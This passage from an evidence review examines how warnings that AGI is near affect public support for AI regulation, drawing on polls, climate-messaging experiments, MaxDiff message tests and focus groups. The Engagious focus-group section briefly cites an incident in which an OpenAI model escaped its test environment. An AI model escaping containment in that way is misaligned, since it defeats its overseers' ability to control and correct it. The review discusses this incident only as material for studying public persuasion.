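Readers of the fear and hope articles also had slightly stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information about AI risks and talk about them. People who had given up would presumably have wanted to hear less about the subject.

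The student acknowledged that the study was a first experiment, done in one summer, and that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The student also struggled to choose among statistical methods and considered some of the findings exploratory. Each emotional tone had only one article, and the articles inevitably differed in other ways. The roles of fear, credibility and response efficacy are less certain than the effects of the articles, because the student randomized only the articles.

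The experiment did not vary AGI's arrival date between articles, so it cannot show whether a near date makes people despair. It does show that an entirely alarming article about fast-moving AI can raise support for regulation.

### Fear and dread

A British climate study suggests that the kind of fear may matter. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. After controlling for gender and the other emotions, a one standard deviation increase in fear was associated with 0.20 standard deviations more support for climate policies, and the same increase in dread with 0.24 standard deviations less.

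The study's press release, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), describes dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, which may leave people feeling powerless. That would fit the worry that near AGI dates make people feel nothing can be done, but the study found no significant link between support for climate policy and helplessness, the emotion it measured that is closest to fatalism. If anything, people who felt more helpless were slightly more supportive.

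There are other reasons not to make much of the result. The researchers tested ten emotions, and neither fear nor dread would be significant after a standard correction for ten tests. People who feel fear often feel dread too, and the model predicts almost no change in support for someone who feels one standard deviation more of both (0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04). Participants also reported their general mood at the end of the survey, not their feelings about climate change. The ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the variation in support.

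Feelings about the problem itself seem to matter much more. In an American study, *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, specific emotions explained half of the variation in support for climate policy. Worry was the strongest predictor, and fear had no association with support after controlling for the other emotions. Both studies are correlational, so neither can show how a message that made people more fearful would affect their support. In the 63-country test, gloomy messages seemed to lower support only among people who already doubted climate change, which looks more like irritation than despair.

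### The belief that nobody can stop AI

Some people are fatalistic about AI. In September 2025, Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported that most readers who commented on one of its polls thought it was already too late to delay superintelligent AI. Yet of the 1,787 readers who answered the poll, 46% wanted to stop AI development immediately and another 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed. These readers chose to take part, so they do not represent the public, and the commenters may have been unlike the other voters. The poll also asked only what AI developers should be allowed to do, so it doesn't show whether voters thought anyone could restrain them. Most of the polls on regulation described earlier have the same limitation, because someone may support a pause while thinking there is no chance of one.

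A German survey comes closer to testing whether fear of losing control of AI leads to resignation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) modeled the answers of 1,506 people surveyed by telephone in June 2023. About 70% at least somewhat agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% wanted legal requirements for AI.

The most frightened people were more likely than those with milder fears to want stricter rules, the opposite of what we would expect if extreme fear led to fatalism. The model estimates that 48% of those who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI thought the European Union's planned rules were not strict enough, compared with 28% of those who somewhat agreed and 17% of those who strongly disagreed. The most frightened were also the least likely to call the rules too strict.

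This is still only a correlation, and people may fear losing control of AI because they think the rules are weak. Only 23% had heard of the EU's rules, so many of the others probably just wanted strict rules in general. People can also fear that AI will become uncontrollable without being sure that it will. A fatalist might have agreed with the statement and then called the rules pointless, but the survey did not offer that answer.

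Fatalism among politicians could matter more than fatalism among voters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often implied that AI's development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper treats this as a belief that AI is inevitable, though it could equally be an experienced legislator's estimate of whether a pause could pass. Believing that superhuman AI might be near did not lead Blumenthal to back a pause, and voters who hear senators call one impossible may come to agree.

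Opponents of data centers have been less resigned. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Residents who fight a data center can see whether they have won, which probably makes it easier to believe their efforts matter. Campaigners who say AGI is near could also mention these victories, although stopping one building is much easier than stopping AGI.

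### How researchers could measure it

The best available evidence on whether a near date makes people feel helpless comes from subjects other than AGI. The "12 years" climate deadline strengthened people's belief that they could act, but 12 years leaves far more time to pass laws than two years would.

Making a problem feel close does not seem to cause resignation either. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' second experiment, personalized stories raised the perceived importance of satellite security by 0.50 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, and support for spending on it by 0.51. People who felt that nothing could be done about attacks on satellites might still have called the problem important, but they would have seen little point in spending money on it. However, the stories made the problem feel personal without suggesting that time was running out.

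Researchers could test this argument directly by giving people a near or far date for AGI and telling a random half of each group that rules could still make a difference. They would then ask people whether regulation would work and whether they wanted it. If near dates cause fatalism, people given the near date should be less confident that regulation would work, and the reassurance should help them more than it helps people given the far date. If that difference in the reassurance's effect were 0.22 standard deviations, as large as the gap between fear appeals with and without reassurance, about 650 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were half as large, the researchers would need about 2,600 in each.

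## Disbelief and distrust of claims that AGI is near

People can become fatalistic about AGI only if they believe it is coming, and many who hear that it is near may not believe the claim. Some will doubt the date, and others will doubt the person who gives it. Listeners might also turn against AI rules because of who is promoting them, which would be worse for campaigners than disbelief.

Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI will arrive by 2029 and that Congress should require safety tests first. A nurse who has watched her hospital struggle with new software for years may think 2029 is far too soon, whoever says it. Her brother may have no opinion about the date but assume that the company head wants to impress investors. Both could still support the tests. Only their neighbor shows a hype backlash in the full sense, because he decides that the tests are part of the sales pitch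 and tells a pollster he opposes them.

Researchers could distinguish these reactions by describing the proposed tests to all participants and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would also hear the forecast from a company head, another would hear it from a university scientist, and the third would hear no forecast.

| Reaction | What the experiment would find |
| --- | --- |
| Disbelief in the date | The forecast does not make people expect AGI sooner, whoever gives it |
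| Distrust of the speaker | The forecast changes expectations less when the company head gives it than when the scientist does |
| Hype backlash | Support for the tests is lower after the company head's forecast than after no forecast, and the scientist's forecast does less damage or none |

The group that hears no forecast is essential for measuring whether each forecast raises support. If 75% of that group support the tests, compared with 77% after the company head's forecast and 80% after the scientist's, the company head's forecast still raised support, but by less than the scientist's.

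### Why people doubt near dates

People may expect AGI too late partly because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. The University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes experiments by Nathan Meikle, a business professor there, in which this bias led people to underestimate what AI can do.

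Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, up from four hours seven months ago. Someone who expects the same four-hour gain every seven months will predict 24-hour tasks after 28 months. If task length instead keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 128 hours by then.

This bias could explain why the public gave a later date than experts did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey about long software tasks, but it can't explain why the median respondent to the 2023 AIMS survey expected AGI within two years. Those respondents probably weren't extrapolating from a trend.

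Meikle also found that people rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves. Campaigners may therefore need to do more than show people a graph of AI progress, since someone can accept all the data and still refuse to believe that a machine will soon do their job.

Disbelief that AGI is near can be reasonable, because a trend can slow down and rapid progress on software tasks doesn't prove that AI will soon be able to look after patients. To attribute disbelief to bias, researchers have to show that people misjudge how fast AI is improving, not just that they disagree with forecasts that AGI is near.

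### Whether frightening warnings cause disbelief

People may also reject a forecast because it frightens them. The best-known evidence comes from climate research. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argued that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people can protect that belief by deciding that global warming is not real or not serious.

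The first of their two experiments involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the researchers measured the students' political attitudes, their skepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. The students then read a news article with either a dire or a hopeful ending. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the dire ending increased skepticism and the hopeful one reduced it. Students whose belief was weak did not show this pattern.

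The endings differed in how hopeful they were, as well as in how frightening. Both versions of the article, which is reprinted in ThinkProgress' *Why science-based (dire) warnings are an essential part of good climate messaging*, described deadly heat waves, stronger hurricanes and disappearing coastlines. The dire version then said that it might be too late and that the problem was too big for science. The hopeful version said that people could reverse global warming, mostly with existing technology. The experiment therefore suggests that hopelessness can cause disbelief, but not that describing a severe danger does. ThinkProgress, which wanted campaigners to keep giving strong warnings, pointed out that their messages were already close to the hopeful version.

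The second experiment had only 45 participants. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* explains that half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the others unscrambled sentences about justice failing. The task was meant to briefly strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. Participants also watched two 30-second climate videos. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were 29% more skeptical and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

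With about 22 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Few short messages have effects that large. A significant result from a study this small is also more likely than one from a large study to be a fluke or to exaggerate a real effect.

The original researchers came to share this worry. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues called the 2011 experiments underpowered and said the influential results needed reassessing, partly because public opinion about climate change had moved since. They proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 participants, but their summary gives no results.

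Other experiments suggest that dire messages do not usually cause disbelief. The British Psychological Society describes one in which people read a text about climate change with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. Those who read the pessimistic ending responded more emotionally and thought climate change was riskier. In the 63-country test by Vlasceanu and colleagues, gloomy messages did not lower average belief in climate change, although they seemed to put off people who already had doubts.

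If the 2011 result is real and applies to AI, campaigners should avoid saying that AGI is two years away and nobody can stop it. They could keep the two-year claim but say that governments have time to pass safety rules, which is closer to the hopeful ending.

Making a technology feel close can also reduce skepticism, though not in a way that helps campaigners. In *Psychological Distance to Science Affects Science Evaluations*, Većkalov, Zarzeczna and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 4,511 people. British participants read about the science of genetically modified food, presented as either close to their own lives or remote from them. Those who read the close version felt more positive about the science and were less skeptical of it. But the measure of skepticism included seeing the technology as risky, so a similar text about AGI might make people believe in it more and worry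 about it less.

The texts varied all four kinds of distance together, so the effect may have had nothing to do with time. They also presented the technology as useful, whereas campaigners present AGI as a threat.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

Leaders of AI companies are the most prominent people saying that AGI is near, and most Americans don't trust them. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 74% of respondents trusted these leaders "not so much" (29%) or not at all (45%), and only 3% trusted them a lot.

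Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, not about trust in forecasts. A person could think that company leaders care only about money and still assume that they know how fast their own technology is improving. Some listeners may find a warning more convincing from a company head, because people don't usually call their own products dangerous. Others will hear it as a boast about the product's power.

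An experiment that varied only the speaker could show which reaction is more common, but none of the AI experiments described so far did this. Menon and Zhang, for example, attributed every forecast to experts.

The closest evidence comes from message tests by Engagious, in which participants responded better when a real incident replaced the warnings from company heads. Distrust of the company heads would explain this, but so would people finding events more convincing than predictions.

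A longer discussion may overcome some disbelief. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation about whether AI threatens human existence. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI if development continued unimpeded rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. Afterward, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Respondents who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

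The paper interprets this as people updating their beliefs, partly because those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident. But people might also have raised both their estimates and their stated confidence to please the speakers. The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk and already put that risk at 50%. It shows that interested people can change their minds after hearing both sides, but not whether a skeptical voter would, or whether a different speaker would have been more persuasive.

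A message can work even on people who distrust the speaker's profession. In the experiments on genetically modified food, Većkalov and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the message's effect depended on how much participants trusted scientists. This finding may not apply to company heads, whose financial interest in AGI is much more obvious.

### The argument that AGI talk serves the industry

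Some critics think the public is right to be suspicious. They argue that AI companies benefit from saying that AGI is near, whether or not it is. The prospect of a machine that could do most jobs attracts investors and makes a company seem too important for governments to ignore. It also draws attention away from the harm that current systems do. Legislators who want advice on regulating AGI are likely to ask the companies that claim to be building it, and those companies could help write rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

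In a milder version of the argument, AGI may be near, but a chief executive's scenario should not determine what governments prepare for. Governments should instead weigh evidence from across the field and divide their effort between present problems and possible later ones. A government that did this might still conclude that AGI is very likely to arrive soon, but it would have better grounds for that conclusion.

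The obvious reply is that a person can profit from a claim that is true. A company head's financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, not a reason to believe the opposite. Some of that evidence comes from people with less to gain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, superforecasters expected AI to master long software tasks even sooner than the experts did. (This milestone is much narrower than AGI.)

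Warning that AI could kill everyone is also a strange way to sell it, because it makes regulation, lawsuits and public anger more likely. The critics can answer that vague talk of danger makes a product sound powerful without leading to any rule that would hurt the company. Each account may be right about some companies, or about the same company at different times.

Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. But they tested public opinion, and legislators have less time and may be easier to distract.

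The critics are right that a company's forecast is weak evidence by itself, but they have not shown that AGI is far away. Campaigners can avoid much of the dispute by citing forecasters who have no stake in the answer. Saying "if they're even half right," as PauseAI advises, may also help, because it doesn't require listeners to trust the companies completely.

### How distrust affects support for rules

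Two people can distrust AI companies equally and reach opposite conclusions about regulation. One thinks AI is an overrated product and a new law would waste time. The other also dismisses the forecast that AGI is near, but wants strict rules because she thinks people who exaggerate to raise money should not be left to police themselves.

Her view seems more common. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards, so at least 60% must hold both views (74 + 86 − 100). Many also want rules for reasons that don't depend on AGI. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

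Expecting companies to be careless may have a similar effect. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, half of Americans thought that expert-level AI would be developed with minimal safeguards. People who expect this have a reason to want the government to require better safeguards.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, in which Justin Bullock and colleagues used data from the 2023 AIMS survey. Respondents answered questions about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development, and about bans on AGI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train such systems, and sentient AI.

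The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, with each additional standard deviation of trust. The first column of figures gives the simple correlation. The next adjusts for demographics, exposure to AI and the other kinds of trust, and the last also adjusts for perceived risk.

| Trust in | Policy | Simple correlation | Adjusted for other trust | Also adjusted for risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
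| AI companies | Slowdown | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| AI companies | Bans | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| AI systems | Slowdown | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| AI systems | Bans | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Government | Slowdown | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Government | Bans | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.20 | 0.12 |

People who distrusted AI companies were more supportive of both slowdowns and bans. A widespread backlash against hype would produce the opposite pattern. Much of the link disappears after adjusting for perceived risk. Distrust of the companies may lead people to think AI is more dangerous and therefore want more restrictions, but fear of AI might equally make people distrust the companies.

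Trust in government is harder to interpret. Its simple correlation with support for restrictions is close to zero, and it becomes positive only after adjusting for trust in AI companies and AI systems. People who trusted the government also tended to trust those companies and systems, and people with that trust were less supportive of restrictions.

Even this link may not be about trust in the usual sense, because two of the three questions in the measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is close to response efficacy. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that mentioned trust, the adjusted figures fell to 0.09 for both policies, and the simple correlations were clearly negative. Believing that a government can regulate AI may therefore matter more for support than liking the government.

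An important limitation of these data as evidence about hype is that people were not asked whether companies exaggerate how near AGI is. They were asked whether they trusted the companies, whether the companies put safety before profits and whether the companies could control their AI systems. Distrust may have nothing to do with hype, since someone may consider a company reckless because they believe its forecasts.

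Distrust could also increase support for some rules and reduce it for others. A voter who distrusts AI companies may welcome a law that makes them liable for harm but oppose a licensing system that the largest companies helped to design. To test whether a company's backing reduces support for a rule, researchers would need to describe the same rule to all participants and tell only some of them that an AI company supports it.

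### Whether a hype backlash has happened

None of the polls and experiments described so far measured whether people had turned against a rule because they thought its supporters were exaggerating. The polls measured support for rules and trust in companies.

People in the technology industry worry about a backlash against AI itself, which would probably raise support for rules. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the question of a looming "techlash" against AI was on the minds of many people in elite discussions. She added that a notable share of people's open-ended answers about AI mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both films are about machines that turn on humans, so people can fear that outcome without having heard any company's forecast.

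Climate research offers a partial parallel. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* found that warning people about manipulation in advance made them better, by 0.68 standard deviations, at recognizing headlines that presented climate change as hopeless. The warning did not make them more skeptical of climate news in general. But people who considered the hopeless headlines more manipulative had slightly weaker intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways.

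That is roughly what we would expect from a hype backlash, in which listeners who feel manipulated become less willing to help. However, people who never intended to change their behavior may also be quicker to call such headlines manipulative. The study also measured what people planned to do themselves, and someone who feels manipulated by a headline can still want a law.

A missed forecast could provide a better test. In one sense, the public's own forecast has already failed, since half of the AIMS respondents who gave a date expected AGI by about mid-2025. Support for regulation did not collapse afterward, and demand for more regulation rose slightly in Quinnipiac's polls. But few people would remember a date they had guessed for a pollster, and some think AI has already matched human thinking. A prominent public forecast that failed might do more damage, as critics of climate deadlines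 have warned.

Support for rules is already so high that a rise would be hard to detect, but polls would easily show a large backlash because support has plenty of room to fall. If 86% of people supported safety standards and a company head's forecast lowered that by three percentage points, an experiment with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Researchers could use the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 to study what happens when a predicted date passes. They could ask people now whether they have heard of the forecast, whether they believe it, whom they trust on AI and which rules they support, then ask the same people again in early 2028. If the forecast has failed by then, a hype backlash would show up as support falling more among people who had believed the forecast than among people who had never heard of it.

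## From agreeing in a poll to acting on it

Most Americans want stricter AI rules, but few treat AI as a priority when they vote. Of 1,000 registered voters polled in late September 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A voter can oppose superintelligence and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, so these figures aren't a sign that fear of AI might sway the midterm elections, although Mousicos (2026) took them as one in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

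### Why legislators respond to salience

Suppose 86% of the 200,000 voters in a congressional district want safety standards for AI, but only 2% would change their vote over the issue. A legislator who opposes the standards disagrees with 172,000 voters but risks losing at most 4,000 votes. If 10,000 people would stop voting for her over gas prices, she has good reason to spend her time on that issue instead.

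Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Barabas suggesting that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mainly decide what happens. In the United States, Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to favor the technology industry, which has a powerful lobby and several political funds for electing legislators reluctant to regulate AI.

Legislators also have to judge which issues matter most to voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

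### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

When pollsters make people choose a single issue, almost nobody chooses AI. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May poll of 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts, 1% said AI should be Congress's top priority. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1% considered AI the biggest issue facing the country. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which used the same question, 2% chose AI and 29% chose the cost of living. In both the June and July polls, 4% ranked AI first or second.

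Many more people name AI when they can choose several issues. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That was far behind the economy (85%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

The single-choice polls may understate how much AI matters to people. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may choose "jobs and the economy", and someone angry that a data center has raised his electricity bill may choose "cost of living".

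A low rank also does not mean legislators will ignore an issue. In Puck's July figures, abortion and gun rights were each the biggest issue for 1% of voters, no more than AI. Few legislators ignore either issue, because organized groups watch how they vote and some people will not support a candidate who disagrees with them on it. Supporters of AI rules could have similar influence without persuading most voters to put AI first, but they would need to organize a minority who do. PauseAI is trying to do this.

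Most voters in the November midterms had bigger concerns than AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. In October polls, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked as the top issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

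Data centers were the AI issue that came closest to affecting votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own communities. In a Gallup poll described by EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters rated data center construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress, while 47% gave that rating to the situation in Iran.

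In Ohio, data centers were an issue in the Senate campaign, and CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed having them in their area voted for the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown. This does not show that the issue won him any votes, since many of those people may have preferred him anyway. It is also weak evidence of their views on AGI.

### Political statements and petitions

Politicians would have a reason to warn people about AI if warnings made them act as well as agree. Battiston and colleagues tested whether warnings have this effect in late 2024, in the three-country experiment described earlier. Some participants read one of three short statements by a fictional politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and lower wages, and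 promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

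| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

According to the paper's abstract, politicizing AI reduces political mobilization. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic one, which is the most like a campaigner's warning, had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. Yet it raised demand for intervention the most, by 6.7 points. Its true effect on signing could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.3, and even a 3.3-point rise would be only about half the rise in demand for intervention.

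Agreement and action differed most clearly for the balanced statement, which made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign a petition. The politician's promise to deal with the problem may have made a petition seem unnecessary, but the pessimistic statement also contained a promise and did not have this effect. Battiston and colleagues found that the drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Hearing that the effects could be good or bad may have left them unsure what to ask for.

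The drop was largest in the United States, at 5.1 points for both the optimistic and the balanced statement. In Germany and Italy it was 1.4 to 3.0 points and not statistically significant, but the differences between countries could be due to chance.

Participants over 65 responded more as campaigners would hope. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. The researchers looked at about a dozen subgroups, which makes flukes more likely, but this effect is about four times its standard error, so it would be hard to explain by chance.

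About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said yes. The survey's design may explain some of this gap, because the polling company did not allow a link to the petitions until the final screen, by which time some people had probably lost interest.

Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so their experiment cannot show whether any statement affected whether people signed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4% in the share of people who sign, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, roughly twice as many as read each statement in this experiment.

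The effect on opinion may not have lasted either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. A survey of that size would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had persisted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half as large.

These results may help explain why AI barely featured in the Facebook posts or the latest election programs of the main parties in the three countries. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, whereas the statements in their study moved people toward the balanced petition. Parties also don't yet know who will gain and who will lose from AI, so they can't tell which voters to appeal to.

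The statements were about jobs and gave no dates. Responses to them show that a warning can raise support without raising willingness to act, but not whether a warning that AGI is near would have the same effect.

### Which messages people find most compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues looked more directly for the messages most likely to get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Their October 2025 test covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

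They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, then did the same with other sets, 15 in all. Suppose a woman sees these four invented messages:

- AI could take your job.
- Chatbots are harming children.
- AI is making the rich richer.
- AI could end humanity.

She picks the first as most compelling and the last as least. Those two choices show which message she finds more compelling in five of the six pairs. They don't show whether she finds the message about children more compelling than the one about the rich, but her answers to other sets can help with that. A simple score for a message is the number of times people pick it as most compelling minus the number of times they pick it as least compelling. If the jobs message appears 100 times and people pick it as most compelling 40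 times and least compelling 10 times, its score is 30.

The method is better than asking people to rate each message from 1 to 10, because many people would give every message an 8. But it only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so the top one could have no effect and the bottom one could still lead people to call their senators. The test had no control group and did not measure opinions before and after, so it cannot show that any message changed anyone's mind or behavior.

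Jobs ranked first of the six themes, children second, and existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it second to last in some groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, in which the speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages scored about average.

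Trippenbach and colleagues, who were not neutral about the outcome, argue that campaigners should start with harms people already worry about and use the resulting pressure to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this strategy could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Legislators who pass such measures might well feel that they have dealt with AI.

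Their focus groups also give reason to doubt that jobs, the winning theme, would lead to action. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Children may therefore be the better theme for a campaign, since parents are more likely to expect the government to help keep a product from harming their child.

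### From present harms to future ones

Campaigners can still raise catastrophic risks despite the ranking. In focus groups Engagious ran in July and August 2026, these risks became convincing to both conservatives and liberals when raised late in a longer argument.

The argument began with current problems, including lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described an emerging problem, the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment. It covered future risks only after these: people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI might threaten humanity by itself. It ended with specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

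Starting with current concerns was probably not enough on its own. Engagious had planned that order from the start, but conservatives found catastrophic risks plausible only after the August script added the OpenAI incident, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious did not report trying the incident without the current concerns, so its results can't show how much the order contributed.

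The results of the two tests are compatible. MaxDiff shows each message as a single sentence alongside three others, which puts claims that need explaining at a disadvantage. The script had time to build up to its most surprising claim. Campaigners who have a few minutes of someone's attention may therefore be able to use an argument that would fail in a single sentence.

Agreement still came with reservations. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Engagious did not report whether anyone who liked the script went on to contact a legislator or ranked AI higher among their concerns.

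### Whether "concrete" means "near"

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels "concrete and immediate", but a threat can be one without the other. It is immediate if it will arrive soon, and concrete if people can picture what would happen and to whom. The invented messages below cover each combination of the two.

| | Soon | Decades away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete | Next spring, your local hospital will replace its receptionists with AI. | In 2060, an AI system cuts off a city's water and the engineers cannot override it. |
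| Abstract | AGI will arrive within two years. | AI may one day threaten humanity. |

The Seismic Foundation, where two of the MaxDiff test's authors work, mostly compared messages that differed in both how soon the harm would happen and how easy it is to picture. Harm to children is happening now and easy to picture, while human extinction lies in the future and is hard to picture. The gap between those themes could come from either difference, or from another, such as how believable the threat is.

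The themes in the middle are more informative. Inequality and mental health problems exist today, while most victims of weapons of mass destruction would be in the future. Yet people picked the messages about inequality and mental health as least compelling more often than those about weapons. If nearness in time mattered most, the order should have been the reverse. Concreteness fits the result better, since a weapon is easier to picture than inequality. But a weapon is also more frightening, which could explain the order too.

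The Engagious result suggests the same thing. The OpenAI incident had already happened, and it made later dangers seem plausible without any claim about when they would arrive. It may have worked because it was real rather than because it was easy to picture. The earlier experiment with stories about single victims helps separate these two explanations, since its most compelling story, about a nerve agent in a hypothetical future, was concrete but neither real nor near.

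In a similar case from outside AI, Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a fictional nuclear war, with raising public concern about nuclear weapons. They add that its audience already knew what Hiroshima had looked like, but nobody has seen comparable pictures of an AI catastrophe.

Residents oppose data centers that companies want to build near them, so the threat is physically close and easy to picture. A forecast of AGI has neither advantage, and in the large replication by Calderon and colleagues, closeness in time barely made people think more concretely. Campaigners who want listeners to picture the danger will probably have to describe it, whatever date they give.

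None of this rules out PauseAI's narrower hope that a near date will make people who already want AI rules care more about them. The closest evidence is the climate experiment in which the "12 years" deadline increased support for making climate change a government priority. For AI, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a near date changes how people rank the issue or what they do about it. Adding a ranking question and a real petition to Menon and Zhang's design would begin to test this.
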